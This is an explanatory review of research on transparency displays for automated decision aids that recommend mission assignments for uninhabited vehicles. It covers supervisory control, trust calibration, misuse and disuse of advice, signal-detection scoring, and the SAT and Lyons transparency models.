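# Transparency displays and automated advice in the supervision of uninhabited vehicles

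## Supervising uninhabited vehicles with the help of imperfect advice

An uninhabited vehicle (UV) is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no person aboard. Operators who supervise several UVs must repeatedly decide which one to send on a mission, and software increasingly recommends an answer. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical case from a simulation at the University of Western Australia. Either a ground vehicle (UGV 1) or an aircraft (UAV 2) could go to a search area. For this mission, travel time counts for 20 per cent of the decision, while fuel consumption and the chance that third parties will discover the vehicle count for 40 per cent each. A map shows each vehicle's route and its figures for these three factors, along with hazards such as thunderstorms, which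 change the figures if they lie on the route. The software compares the two vehicles and lists the ground vehicle as Plan A and the aircraft as Plan B. The operator has 60 seconds to pick one.

The software calculates that the ground vehicle is faster and uses less fuel, while the aircraft is harder to discover, so the ground vehicle leads by 60 points to 40. If the software left out a hazard that raises the ground vehicle's fuel consumption above the aircraft's, the 40 points for fuel should go to the aircraft, which should then win by 80 to 20. The screen would still show the ground vehicle, UGV 1, as Plan A because the software didn't account for the hazard.

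The choice of vehicle is a mission assignment, and the software that recommends one is a decision aid (the Western Australian researchers call theirs the Recommender). A transparency display shows, next to the advice, how the aid reached it, including, for instance, which hazards it counted and how much each one added. An operator who checks the display can notice that the fuel hazard is missing and send the aircraft instead.

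### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, as in this example, a person directs vehicles by setting goals, approving plans and stepping in when necessary, while automation handles the moment-to-moment control. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the operator's work as a cycle of five functions: planning a task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring what the computer does, intervening when the plan has run its course or the computer needs help, and learning for the next round. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, notes that how much an operator has to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instruction were.

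A widely used ten-level scale describes how a person and a computer divide the work, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts without regard to the person. Mission assignment with a decision aid is usually at level 4, where the computer suggests one alternative, or level 5, where it also carries out the suggestion if the operator approves.

The pressure to put one person in charge of several vehicles comes largely from staffing. When Mitchell and colleagues wrote, a single Predator, a large armed drone, needed a crew of three and a support staff many times that size, and the armed forces wanted to reverse that ratio. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, describe the US Department of Defense's plan to move operators from controlling one vehicle on one mission to managing many vehicles on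 many missions. They were not confident that the equipment was ready, because displays at the time already had difficulty supporting control of even one vehicle. More recently, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, present a design for managing several uncrewed aircraft from a fighter, in which people still define the objectives, set priorities and make decisions.

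How many vehicles can one person handle? A simple formula, known as fan-out, gives a first estimate:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Here NT is neglect time, how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and IT is interaction time, how long the operator needs to correct it. Suppose a vehicle can run alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. One person can then manage 9/3 + 1, or four vehicles. Mitchell and colleagues regard this estimate as too generous because it ignores the time a vehicle waits while the operator deals with another one or has not noticed that it needs attention. Both delays are added to IT in the denominator, so with one minute of queueing and half a minute of unnoticed trouble, the estimate falls to 9/4.5 + 1, or three.

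Delays in attending to a vehicle can be dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1999 Predator accident in Bosnia, in which icing added so much to the crew's workload that they did not attend to the aircraft soon enough. They believe automatic flight control would have prevented the accident.

A planner that proposes assignments cuts interaction time, because the operator reviews a plan instead of composing one. Operators still need this help after the vehicles leave. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation in which one person runs two reconnaissance aircraft, a surface vessel and an armed aircraft. The vehicles search for targets, and when one finds something, the operator has to identify it and give it a priority. If the target is hostile, at least one vehicle must then track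 it until the operator approves a strike. Each discovery therefore takes a vehicle off its current task (retasking) and disrupts the schedule of the others (replanning). The planner recommends a new schedule, which the operator accepts, rejects or modifies. The operator may have minutes, hours or even days to make such choices before a mission, but may have only seconds during one. Checking a recommendation also takes time, so a busy operator always has a reason not to check.

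### Why the advice is sometimes wrong

A planner of this kind optimises an objective function, a formula that scores every candidate plan. The designers choose the variables in advance and usually fix their weights as well. Clare and colleagues call such algorithms "brittle" because factors the designers did not identify or could not quantify have no effect on the score. If the formula covers only time, discoverability and fuel, the planner can calculate every score correctly and still wrongly recommend sending the ground vehicle through a village that the commander has just promised to keep clear of military traffic.

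The weights can fail in a similar way. If a commander decides halfway through the day that speed now matters more than concealment, a planner that still has the old weights will keep optimizing for the earlier priorities.

The aid's data may also be wrong. The Western Australian simulation builds in two such faults. The aid may omit a relevant hazard, as in the opening example, or include it at the wrong size. For instance, a hazard might add 14 minutes to the aircraft's journey when the aid adds only 10. A four-minute error would usually be harmless, but if the two vehicles' travel times are close, it can make the slower one look faster and give it the 20 points for time, which is enough to reverse a 60 to 40 result. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, also mention old information as something that makes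 an aid's inputs less reliable. A storm report, for example, may have been accurate when it came in but wrong an hour later, once the storm had moved onto the route.

An aid can make the right recommendation from faulty information. For example, it can miscalculate a delay and still recommend the right vehicle because other factors outweigh the error. An operator who judges the aid only by whether its choices turn out well will miss such faults until one leads to a bad recommendation.

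Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, use the term imperfect automation for decision aids that are not perfectly reliable or not robust enough across the conditions in which people use them. They think very reliable decision algorithms are rarely available, so a person should make the final choice in high-risk decisions. They also give this role to a person because a commander's goals change, unanticipated events occur, and somebody has to prevent attacks on friendly forces. Leaving the final choice to a person assumes that the person can tell when to overrule the aid.

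### Misuse, disuse, calibration and bias

The field's terms for two opposite operator errors come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underutilisation. Research on vehicle assignment applies these terms to single decisions. Misuse means accepting incorrect advice, such as sending UGV 1 when the omitted fuel hazard makes UAV 2 the better choice. Disuse means rejecting correct advice. For example, an operator whose aid made a mistake on the last mission might send the aircraft this time, even though every figure behind Plan A is correct.

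With only two vehicles, an operator who rejects bad advice is left with the right choice. In a larger fleet, the operator can correctly reject the recommended vehicle and still pick another wrong one. Chen and colleagues class that outcome simply as error.

Trust is an attitude, rather than a behavior like misuse or disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust an aid and still have no time to consult it. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

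An operator's trust can match an aid's average reliability and still be wrong for particular missions. Suppose an aid picks the right vehicle on 95 per cent of missions over open country and 65 per cent along the coast, with equal numbers of each. An operator who expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time everywhere is correct about the average, but trusts the aid too much at the coast and too little over open country. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A usefully calibrated operator would check coastal recommendations closely and accept most of those for open country.

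Automation bias concerns how the operator reaches a decision. Mitchell and colleagues define it as failing to search for, or disregarding, information that contradicts a computer-generated solution. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error that can result. In a commission error, a person follows an automated directive without verifying it or in spite of contrary evidence. For example, an operator might approve Plan A without looking at the map, which clearly shows a hazard symbol on the ground vehicle's route. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. For example, a bridge might close on the ground vehicle's route when the vehicle is already under way. The planner issues no alert, and the operator, who has come to wait for alerts, leaves the vehicle heading for the bridge.

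Bias and misuse often occur together, but each can occur without the other. An operator may study the map conscientiously, get the arithmetic wrong and accept a bad plan, which is misuse without bias. An operator who approves every recommendation unread on a day when the aid happens to make no mistakes shows bias without misuse, and their record will look perfect.

### What transparency is meant to do

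Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as how well an interface enables an operator to understand an automated agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The term can be confusing because engineers also use it to mean nearly the opposite. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) distinguish "seeing-through" from "seeing-into". A remote-controlled robot arm is transparent in the first sense when its user forgets the machine is there. Research on decision aids uses the second sense, in which the display makes the automation conspicuous so that a person can inspect it.

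In a vehicle assignment example from Chen and colleagues, an aid recommends a vehicle that is not the closest to the target, which looks like a mistake. The display uses the size of each vehicle's icon to show how soon it could arrive, and the icon's opacity to show how well it suits the task. The closest vehicle's icon is large but faint because the vehicle lacks equipment the mission needs. The operator can see at a glance why the aid chose another vehicle and has no cause to reject the recommendation.

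In that case the display increases acceptance, but it should reduce acceptance when the reasoning is bad. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. Someone who can see that an aid is unreliable ought to trust it less. A display that led operators to accept more advice regardless of its quality would have failed at its purpose, even if they liked it.

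When an automated aid recommends an action, such as "Send UGV 1", a designer can show or withhold the comparison of time, discoverability and fuel behind it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) point out that the same comparison could appear without a recommendation, leaving operators to make their own choice. They use the word transparency only for cases in which the information accompanies advice.

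A record of past reliability also differs from transparency, which is supposed to supply evidence about the case at hand. If an aid has been right on 90 of its last 100 missions, the operator knows roughly how reliable it is, but not whether it is wrong about the current mission. The distinction is less clear in practice, since Chen and colleagues include past performance among the things a transparent interface may show. Even so, a display that showed only a track record would leave the operator in the opening example unable to find the missing hazard.

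A transparency display also differs from an explanation given on request. The paper *Adaptable Automation Transparency* cites a definition of transparency from the US National Academies, "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system", which implies that the information is available while the operator is deciding. Operators have to ask for an explanation on request, and an operator who suspects nothing has no reason to ask. However, a standing display takes up screen space and reading time on every mission, including the many on which the aid is right. Some designs compromise by letting the operator choose how much of the reasoning to see.

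### From feedback to transparency

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the existing literature on supervisory control for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and is the source of the ten-level scale described above. Such a scale describes who decides and who acts, but gives much less information about whether the person can follow what the computer is doing.

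Poor feedback from automation became a prominent worry at the end of the 1980s. Norman (1989) argued that automation had reached an intermediate stage where it could take over work from people but could not cope with every abnormality or provide the continual feedback that human colleagues normally give one another. He thought it should become either less intelligent or more so. In the subtitle of the published version, *The “problem” of automation* (1990), he attributes the problem to inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than "over-automation". Later writers discussed the same concern under the names visibility and observability.

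Lee and See tied the concern to trust, arguing that appropriate trust in an automated system rests on information about its purpose (what its designers meant it for), its process (how it works) and its performance (how well it does). Vehicle planners of the period offered little information about process. Mitchell and colleagues recount that operators in a US defence research programme on teams of uncrewed combat aircraft could understand the automation's plans but not the rationale for them, so they could not judge whether a plan was good or foresee the effects of changing it.

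In the 2010s researchers turned these ideas into models that could guide display design. Chen and colleagues published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model in 2014. It divides information about an agent into its goals, its reasoning and the outcomes it projects. They developed the model alongside two Department of Defense projects, one on a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers on foot and one on a planner for mixed groups of uninhabited vehicles. Another model, by Lyons, covered the information robots should convey to people and the information they need about the people they work with. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2021 and found 17 experiments that met their criteria. Just over half were military, and eight used the SAT model. The Western Australian researchers drew on both models and on advice from Australian Defence for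 their vehicle displays.

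## The mission assignment task and how the use of advice is scored

The University of Western Australia experiments all use versions of the task in the opening example. Each mission has one right answer, which the experimenters know in advance, so they can score every acceptance or rejection of advice as right or wrong. This is rarely possible in real operations, because nobody finds out how the vehicle that stayed behind would have performed.

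Most participants are university students. They watch a presentation of about 20 minutes, practise on 20 missions without the aid, and then learn how the Recommender works. The experiment itself has 120 to 200 missions, and a session lasts two to two and a half hours in total. Participants can earn a bonus for good performance.

### One mission from start to finish

A mission opens with a written statement of its purpose, which adds realism but does not affect the answer. The map shows each vehicle's path and its scores for the three capabilities (time to destination, discoverability and fuel consumption). Lower scores are better for all three.

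Another window shows the importance weights, which add up to 100. The experimenters set these for each mission, and the aid does not influence them. The vehicle with the lower score on a capability gets all of that capability's weight, and the vehicle with the higher total is the correct choice. The size of the lead does not matter, so a vehicle that arrives one minute sooner gets the same weight as one that arrives an hour sooner.

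With an easy set of weights (80, 10 and 10), the operator only has to find out which vehicle is better on the capability worth 80. With a hard set (45, 45 and 10, or 40, 30 and 30), no capability is worth more than half the total, so the vehicle that is better on any two capabilities is the better choice. Missions with hard sets take longer because the operator has to compare at least two pairs of scores, and a third if each vehicle is better on one of the first two. Gegoff and colleagues used hard sets for 60 per cent of missions in their 2023 experiment.

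The operator has to adjust the vehicles' scores for any environmental factors on their paths. These can be hazards, or they can help a vehicle, for instance by making it harder to discover. Four yellow symbols on the map represent the factors, each with a letter for the capability it affects (T, D or F), a plus or minus sign and a number. Symbols that lie off both paths are irrelevant. Most versions of the task have one to three relevant factors per mission, and some include missions with none.

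The Recommender makes the same calculation to pick Plan A. Participants had 60 seconds to accept or reject this plan in the experiments by Gegoff and colleagues, and 25 seconds in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which counted a missing answer as wrong. One experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* allowed 30 seconds. In the other, participants had six seconds to view the weights and factors, with the vehicles' scores and the advice hidden, and then up to 24 seconds to decide.

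After each mission, participants usually learn whether the aid was right and whether they were right themselves. They need this feedback to judge the aid, because the instructions describe it only in general terms, for example as "highly reliable" but not perfect. Operators in the field would seldom get such prompt and complete feedback, so participants may form a more accurate idea of the aid's reliability than operators could.

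### How the experimenters make the aid wrong

The experimenters make the aid omit a relevant factor or miscalculate its effect, and it may do both on missions with several relevant factors. The aid never uses outdated weights or overlooks a consideration outside the three capabilities, so the task tests whether operators can catch faulty data but not whether they can catch a faulty objective function.

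Consider a mission with a storm on Vehicle 1's path that adds 9 to its time:

| Capability | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45 | 20 + 9 = 29 | 26 | Vehicle 2 |
| Discoverability | 45 | 30 | 34 | Vehicle 1 |
| Fuel consumption | 10 | 12 | 10 | Vehicle 2 |

Vehicle 2 gets the weights for time and fuel and wins by 55 to 45. If the aid omits the storm, it gives Vehicle 1 a time of 20, which beats Vehicle 2's 26. Vehicle 1 then appears to win by 90 to 10, and the aid wrongly lists it as Plan A. The wrong answer has a much wider margin than the right one, so a wide margin is no reason to skip checking the advice.

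Now suppose the aid accounts for the storm but adds 7 instead of 9. Vehicle 1's time comes to 27, which is still longer than Vehicle 2's 26, so the aid correctly recommends Vehicle 2 despite the error. If it had added 5, Vehicle 1's time would have come to 25 and the advice would have been wrong. Gegoff and colleagues call an error consequential if it makes the advice wrong and inconsequential if it doesn't.

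The experimenters include inconsequential errors on purpose. Without them, any error in the aid's figures would mean that Plan A was wrong, and participants could choose Plan B as soon as they spotted one, without working out which vehicle was better. In both *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 10 per cent of the missions with correct advice contained an inconsequential error.

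That share makes the shortcut less attractive, but participants could still do well with it. Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 missions, and 8 of those 80 contain a harmless error. A participant who spotted every error and always responded by choosing Plan B would reject all 20 wrong recommendations and 8 right ones, and would still be correct on 92 missions. In their 2025 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues made harmless errors more common, which makes the shortcut less accurate.

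### Counting right and wrong decisions

The operator can accept or reject advice that is correct or incorrect, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an operator who completes 100 missions with an 80 per cent reliable aid:

| | Advice correct (80 missions) | Advice incorrect (20 missions) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 72 hits | 6 false alarms |
| Operator rejects | 8 misses | 14 correct rejections |

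The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, here 72/80, or 0.90. The correct rejection rate is the share of incorrect recommendations that the operator rejects, here 14/20, or 0.70. Rejecting a correct recommendation is a miss, which counts as disuse, and accepting an incorrect one is a false alarm, which counts as misuse. The false alarm rate is 1 minus the correct rejection rate, or 0.30. The term "false alarm" comes from signal detection research and is awkward here because no alarm is involved.

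In 2023, Gegoff and colleagues used a stricter definition of a hit. Participants had to choose a plan and say whether the aid's information was accurate, and an acceptance counted as a hit only if both answers were right. In the storm mission, an operator who accepted Vehicle 2 without noticing that the aid had added 7 instead of 9 would score a hit under the usual definition but not under this one. They also defined reliability more strictly, as the share of missions on which both the information and the advice were correct. An aid they called 65 per cent reliable therefore recommended the right vehicle on more than 65 per cent of missions. The hit rates from this experiment are not directly comparable with those from the others.

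Overall accuracy in the example is (72 + 14)/100, or 0.86. Accepting every recommendation without checking it would score 0.80, so the operator's checking gained only six more correct choices per hundred missions. The operator might have done as well working alone. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants chose the right vehicle on 86 per cent of their training missions, before they had any help from the aid.

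Hits also count for more than correct rejections in the accuracy score, because correct advice is more common. With an 80 per cent reliable aid, a five-point gain in the hit rate raises accuracy by four points, while the same gain in the correct rejection rate raises it by one. A display could therefore improve operators' overall accuracy while making them worse at catching bad advice.

### Sensitivity and response bias

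Neither the hit rate nor the correct rejection rate alone shows how well an operator tells good advice from bad. An operator can raise the hit rate to 1.00 by accepting all advice, or the correct rejection rate to 1.00 by rejecting all of it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that the proportion of correct answers has the same weakness, because it depends on both the ability to discriminate and a general tendency to say yes or no.

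Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that on each mission the operator has some evidence in favour of the advice. This evidence tends to be stronger when the advice is correct, but operators sometimes misread numbers, skip a capability or run out of time. The operator accepts the advice if the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. The criterion is lower for lenient operators, who accept advice on weak evidence, than for suspicious ones.

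On a graph, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for missions with correct advice and one for missions with incorrect advice. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Response bias, or c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the peaks. The formulas are:

d-prime = z(hit rate) - z(false alarm rate)

c = -0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

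The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.90) is 1.28 because 90 per cent of the curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. For the operator in the example, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.30) is -0.52, so d-prime is about 1.81 and c is about -0.38. (Some teaching materials, such as the online tutorial *Signal Detection*, reverse the signs of z and subtract in the opposite order, which gives the same d-prime.)

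A d-prime of 0 means that the operator can't tell correct advice from incorrect, and higher values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 means that the operator has no bias toward agreeing or disagreeing with the aid. Negative values, like this operator's, mean some tendency to agree.

### How much agreement is rational?

A tendency to agree with a fairly reliable aid is sensible. If the aid is right on 80 per cent of missions and an operator checks a recommendation and finds the evidence evenly balanced, the recommendation is still four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the operator should accept it.

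Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the general rule for placing the criterion, and it takes only a few steps to apply it here. Let p be the aid's reliability, meaning the share of missions on which its advice is correct. If both kinds of error cost the same, the operator should accept whenever the advice is more likely to be correct than incorrect, given the evidence x. By Bayes' rule, that is when:

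p × f(x | correct) > (1 - p) × f(x | incorrect)

Here f is the height of each bell curve at x. Dividing both sides shows that the operator should accept when the ratio of the two heights, f(x | correct) / f(x | incorrect), is greater than (1 - p)/p. If the curves have the same width and x is measured from the midpoint between them, this ratio equals e raised to the power (d-prime × x). The best criterion is the point where the two sides are equal:

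e^(d-prime × c) = (1 - p)/p

Taking logarithms gives:

c = ln[(1 - p)/p] / d-prime

For the example, this is ln(0.20/0.80)/1.81, or about -0.77. The operator's actual c was -0.38, so this person agreed with the aid less than would have been best for accuracy. The next table shows what would happen if the operator kept the same sensitivity but changed the criterion:

| Strategy | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Accuracy |
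|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (c = 0) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The operator in the example (c = -0.38) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Best bias for accuracy (c = -0.77) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The most accurate strategy accepts almost half of the bad advice. It is only about one point more accurate than the operator's own strategy, so a commander who worries about bad recommendations might well prefer the operator's.

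The formula can account for such worries. If accepting bad advice is Q times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the best c rises by ln(Q)/d-prime. With an 80 per cent reliable aid and a Q of 4, the greater harm of accepting bad advice exactly offsets the aid's reliability, and the best c is 0. If Q is 10, the best c is about +0.51, and the operator should lean towards rejecting the advice.

The best c also depends on sensitivity. For an operator half as sensitive as the one in the example, it is about -1.54, which means accepting nearly all advice, because someone who can barely spot bad advice does better by relying on the aid's record. If a display doubled the sensitivity of the operator in the example, the best c would be about -0.38. A display that helps people tell good advice from bad should therefore make it rational to agree with the aid less often, provided that the aid's reliability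 and the consequences of errors stay the same.

For these reasons, a negative c is not by itself evidence of automation bias. In the first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which used an 80 per cent reliable aid, the average c ranged from -0.30 to -0.48, depending on the display. A c of -0.48 would maximise accuracy for an operator with a d-prime of about 2.9, but the participants' hit rates suggest that theirs was closer to 2. If so, they would have been more accurate had they agreed with the aid slightly more often. To diagnose automation bias, a researcher would also need to know whether participants had looked at the evidence against the advice.

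### When the formulas become unreliable

The formulas give no finite value when an operator accepts every correct recommendation or rejects every incorrect one, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The Western Australian researchers therefore replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n - 0.5)/n. For the hit rate, n is the number of missions with correct advice, and for the false alarm rate it is the number with incorrect advice.

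This adjustment has a side effect when correct advice is much more common than incorrect advice. Suppose an operator makes no mistakes in a block of 50 missions, 40 with correct advice and 10 with incorrect advice. The adjustment changes the hit rate from 1 to 0.9875 and the false alarm rate from 0 to 0.05. That gives a d-prime of about 3.89 and a c of about -0.30, so a perfect operator appears inclined to agree with the aid. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the adjustment gives biased estimates of sensitivity, although it is the most common remedy. An alternative is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of missions of each kind, before calculating any rates.

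A block also has only ten incorrect recommendations, so a single decision moves the correct rejection rate by ten points. If the otherwise perfect operator had accepted one of the ten, d-prime would have dropped from 3.89 to 3.52. Researchers therefore measure how an operator responds to bad advice less precisely than how they respond to good advice, even though bad advice is usually the greater worry.

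The formulas also assume that both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation. If they don't, d-prime changes with the operator's willingness to accept advice and is no longer a pure measure of discrimination. The standard deviations may differ in this task because an omitted hazard may be obvious to anyone who looks for it, while a small miscalculation may be hard to find. Evidence about incorrect advice could therefore vary more than evidence about correct advice. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that researchers can test for equal standard deviations with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. In 2023 Gegoff and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 10, and ratings of that kind could be used for such a test.

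### Time, workload, trust and usability

Decision time is the time a participant takes to choose a vehicle. The researchers average it over correct decisions only, so it doesn't show how quickly people accept bad advice.

For workload, several of the experiments use the NASA Task Load Index, which participants fill in after a block of missions or at the end. They rate six things from 0 to 100: mental, physical and temporal demands, performance, effort and frustration. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of these and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each rating is multiplied by the number of times the participant picked that item, and the sum is divided by 15. For example, a participant might give these answers:

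| Item | Rating | Times picked | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 970, which gives a workload score of about 65. Other experiments use the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique, in which participants have five seconds after each mission to rate their workload from 1 to 10. These ratings can show which missions were demanding, whereas a questionnaire at the end of a block gives only an overall impression.

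The trust questionnaire has six statements, such as "I trust the Recommender", which participants rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Because participants answer it after a whole block of missions, the questionnaire can't show whether they trusted the aid more when its advice was correct. To judge calibration, researchers have to compare the score with the aid's reliability.

The System Usability Scale has ten statements about how easy and pleasant a system is to use. Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, with the scoring reversed for some statements, and researchers multiply the total by 2.5 to get a score out of 100. The score is not a percentage of satisfied users, and a score above 50 is not necessarily good. Gegoff and colleagues obtained scores between 50 and 70 in their 2025 experiment and interpreted them as only "ok-to-good", with room to improve the display.

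## What a transparency display shows and which errors it can reveal

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts the information a display could show about an automated aid into three levels. Chen and colleagues based it partly on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes three levels of an operator's understanding: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together and projecting what will happen next.

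### The levels of the SAT model

Chen and colleagues illustrate the levels with IMPACT, a prototype for supervising a mixed team of uninhabited vehicles. The operator calls a "play", a template for a common manoeuvre, and the software works out which vehicles should carry it out and how.

Level 1 shows the aid's current goal, the action it proposes and its progress. For IMPACT, this includes the goal of the play and each vehicle's role, route, fuel, speed and altitude. It also includes weather reports, sensor feeds and threat conditions, which the operator can use to check the plan.

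Level 2 shows why the aid proposes that action, including the constraints it used. For IMPACT, these include each vehicle's range, sensors, fuel consumption rate and communication delays. If the planner rejects the nearest aircraft because its radio link is likely to drop out on the way, a level 2 display would show the expected drop-outs.

Level 3 covers what the aid projects will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the projection is. Chen and colleagues suggest a timeline where the size of each vehicle's bar shows how long its task will take, and a map where wide margins around a path show uncertainty about how the vehicle will carry out the plan. They also suggest colour-coding the reliability of the planner's inputs, so that an operator can see when a plan depends on an old weather report.

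In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues don't think a transparent display always needs all three. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. An operator with such a display could see that a mission is projected to take 40 minutes, but not that the planner left out a storm that will make it take 50.

The levels overlap. For example, Chen and colleagues list past performance under both level 2 and level 3.

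Lyons's robot-to-human model divides the information differently, into four parts described in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian Department of Defence. The intentional model covers what the robot is for, and the task model covers its current goals, progress, capabilities and tendency to make errors. The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions, and the environmental model covers how it senses its surroundings.

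Lyons gives the example of a robot that combines satellite images with data from ground sensors to locate emergency zones. If somebody compromises the ground sensors, an operator who knows the robot uses them can take over. The robot's calculations wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would process false readings the same way as true ones.

### The Western Australian displays

In 2023, Gegoff and colleagues compared medium and high levels of transparency. Both displays had a table with a row for each capability, and capabilities with higher weights had taller rows. Each row labelled one vehicle "Better" and the other "Poorer".

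The display had three bar graphs beside the table, one for each capability. Each graph had a bar for each vehicle, and shorter bars were better. At medium transparency, the bars showed only the scores the aid had calculated after adjusting for hazards and other environmental factors.

At high transparency, the graphs also showed how the aid had arrived at each score. Symbols above the bar showed which factors the aid had taken into account. The bar showed the original score and, in grey, the amount the aid had added or subtracted. The final score was underlined. A green outline marked the better vehicle's bar for each capability.

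The 2023 experiment had no low-transparency condition, because earlier studies had consistently found poor results with so little information. Gegoff and colleagues included one in 2025, which had neither the graphs nor the sized rows. In the half of the experiment with recommendations, participants in this condition saw the advice, the map and the weights, but nothing about how the aid had calculated the scores.

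### What an error looks like on each display

The storm mission from the previous section shows what an operator has to do to find an error. The storm raises Vehicle 1's time from 20 to 29, so Vehicle 2, with a time of 26, is the right choice. The aid wrongly recommends Vehicle 1 if it omits the storm or adds only 5 for it.

| | Low transparency | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
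| Aid omits the storm | Vehicle 1 is Plan A | Vehicle 1's time bar shows 20 | The bar shows 20, with no storm symbol |
| Aid adds 5 instead of 9 | Vehicle 1 is Plan A | Vehicle 1's time bar shows 25 | The bar shows 20 + 5 = 25, with a storm symbol |
| What the operator must compare | Plan A with their own full solution | Each bar with the map's score, adjusted for factors on the path | Symbols and amounts on the map with those on the graph |

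At low transparency, the two errors look the same, and the operator has to solve the whole mission to discover either of them.

At medium transparency, the operator has to find Vehicle 1's time on the map, notice the storm on its path, add 9 to 20 and compare the result with the bar. Omissions are slightly easier to spot because the bar still shows the map's original score although a relevant symbol lies on the path.

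The high-transparency display removes most of the arithmetic. The operator can find an omission by looking for a symbol that is on a vehicle's path but not above its bar, and a miscalculation by comparing the 5 on the graph with the 9 on the map.

In both cases the operator still has to look at the map, because the graph alone looks consistent: 20 with nothing added is 20, and 20 plus 5 is 25. The green outline and the "Better" label would favour Vehicle 1 on time, because the aid derives them from the faulty score. The most noticeable parts of the display therefore support the wrong choice, while the evidence against it is a missing symbol or a small number.

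The display doesn't work out whether an error changes the answer, so an operator who finds one must compare 29 with 26 and add up the weights again. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that future studies could let operators adjust a plan using corrected information.

### The Army's multi-vehicle displays

US Army researchers tested two displays based on IMPACT. The operator directed six vehicles, two each in the air, on the ground and on the water. An aid proposed a Plan A and a backup Plan B, and the display explained them with text and graphics. In three of every eight events Plan A was wrong, because the aid didn't have an update to the commander's intent or some other piece of intelligence.

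To find this kind of error, the operator has to notice what the explanation leaves out, which is quite different from comparing a 5 with a 9. Suppose the commander sends a message that the vehicles must now stay out of sight of a harbour. The aid recommends the fastest boat, and its explanation accurately describes the boat's speed, sensors and arrival time. The operator has to notice that the explanation omits concealment and connect this with the message. A display that lists the factors the aid used can help, but the operator must have read the message to know that concealment is missing.

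### Ecological displays

Kilgore and Voshell (2014), in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, take a different approach, ecological interface design. It developed in fields such as nuclear power and is meant to turn abstract relationships into visual features that people can see directly. One of their designs is the display described earlier, in which an icon's size shows how soon a vehicle could arrive and its opacity shows how well the vehicle's sensors suit the task.

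A map can show why a route bends around a threat, but not why a distant vehicle was chosen over nearer ones. To understand that choice on a conventional display, the operator would have to click on each vehicle and remember its details to compare it with the others.

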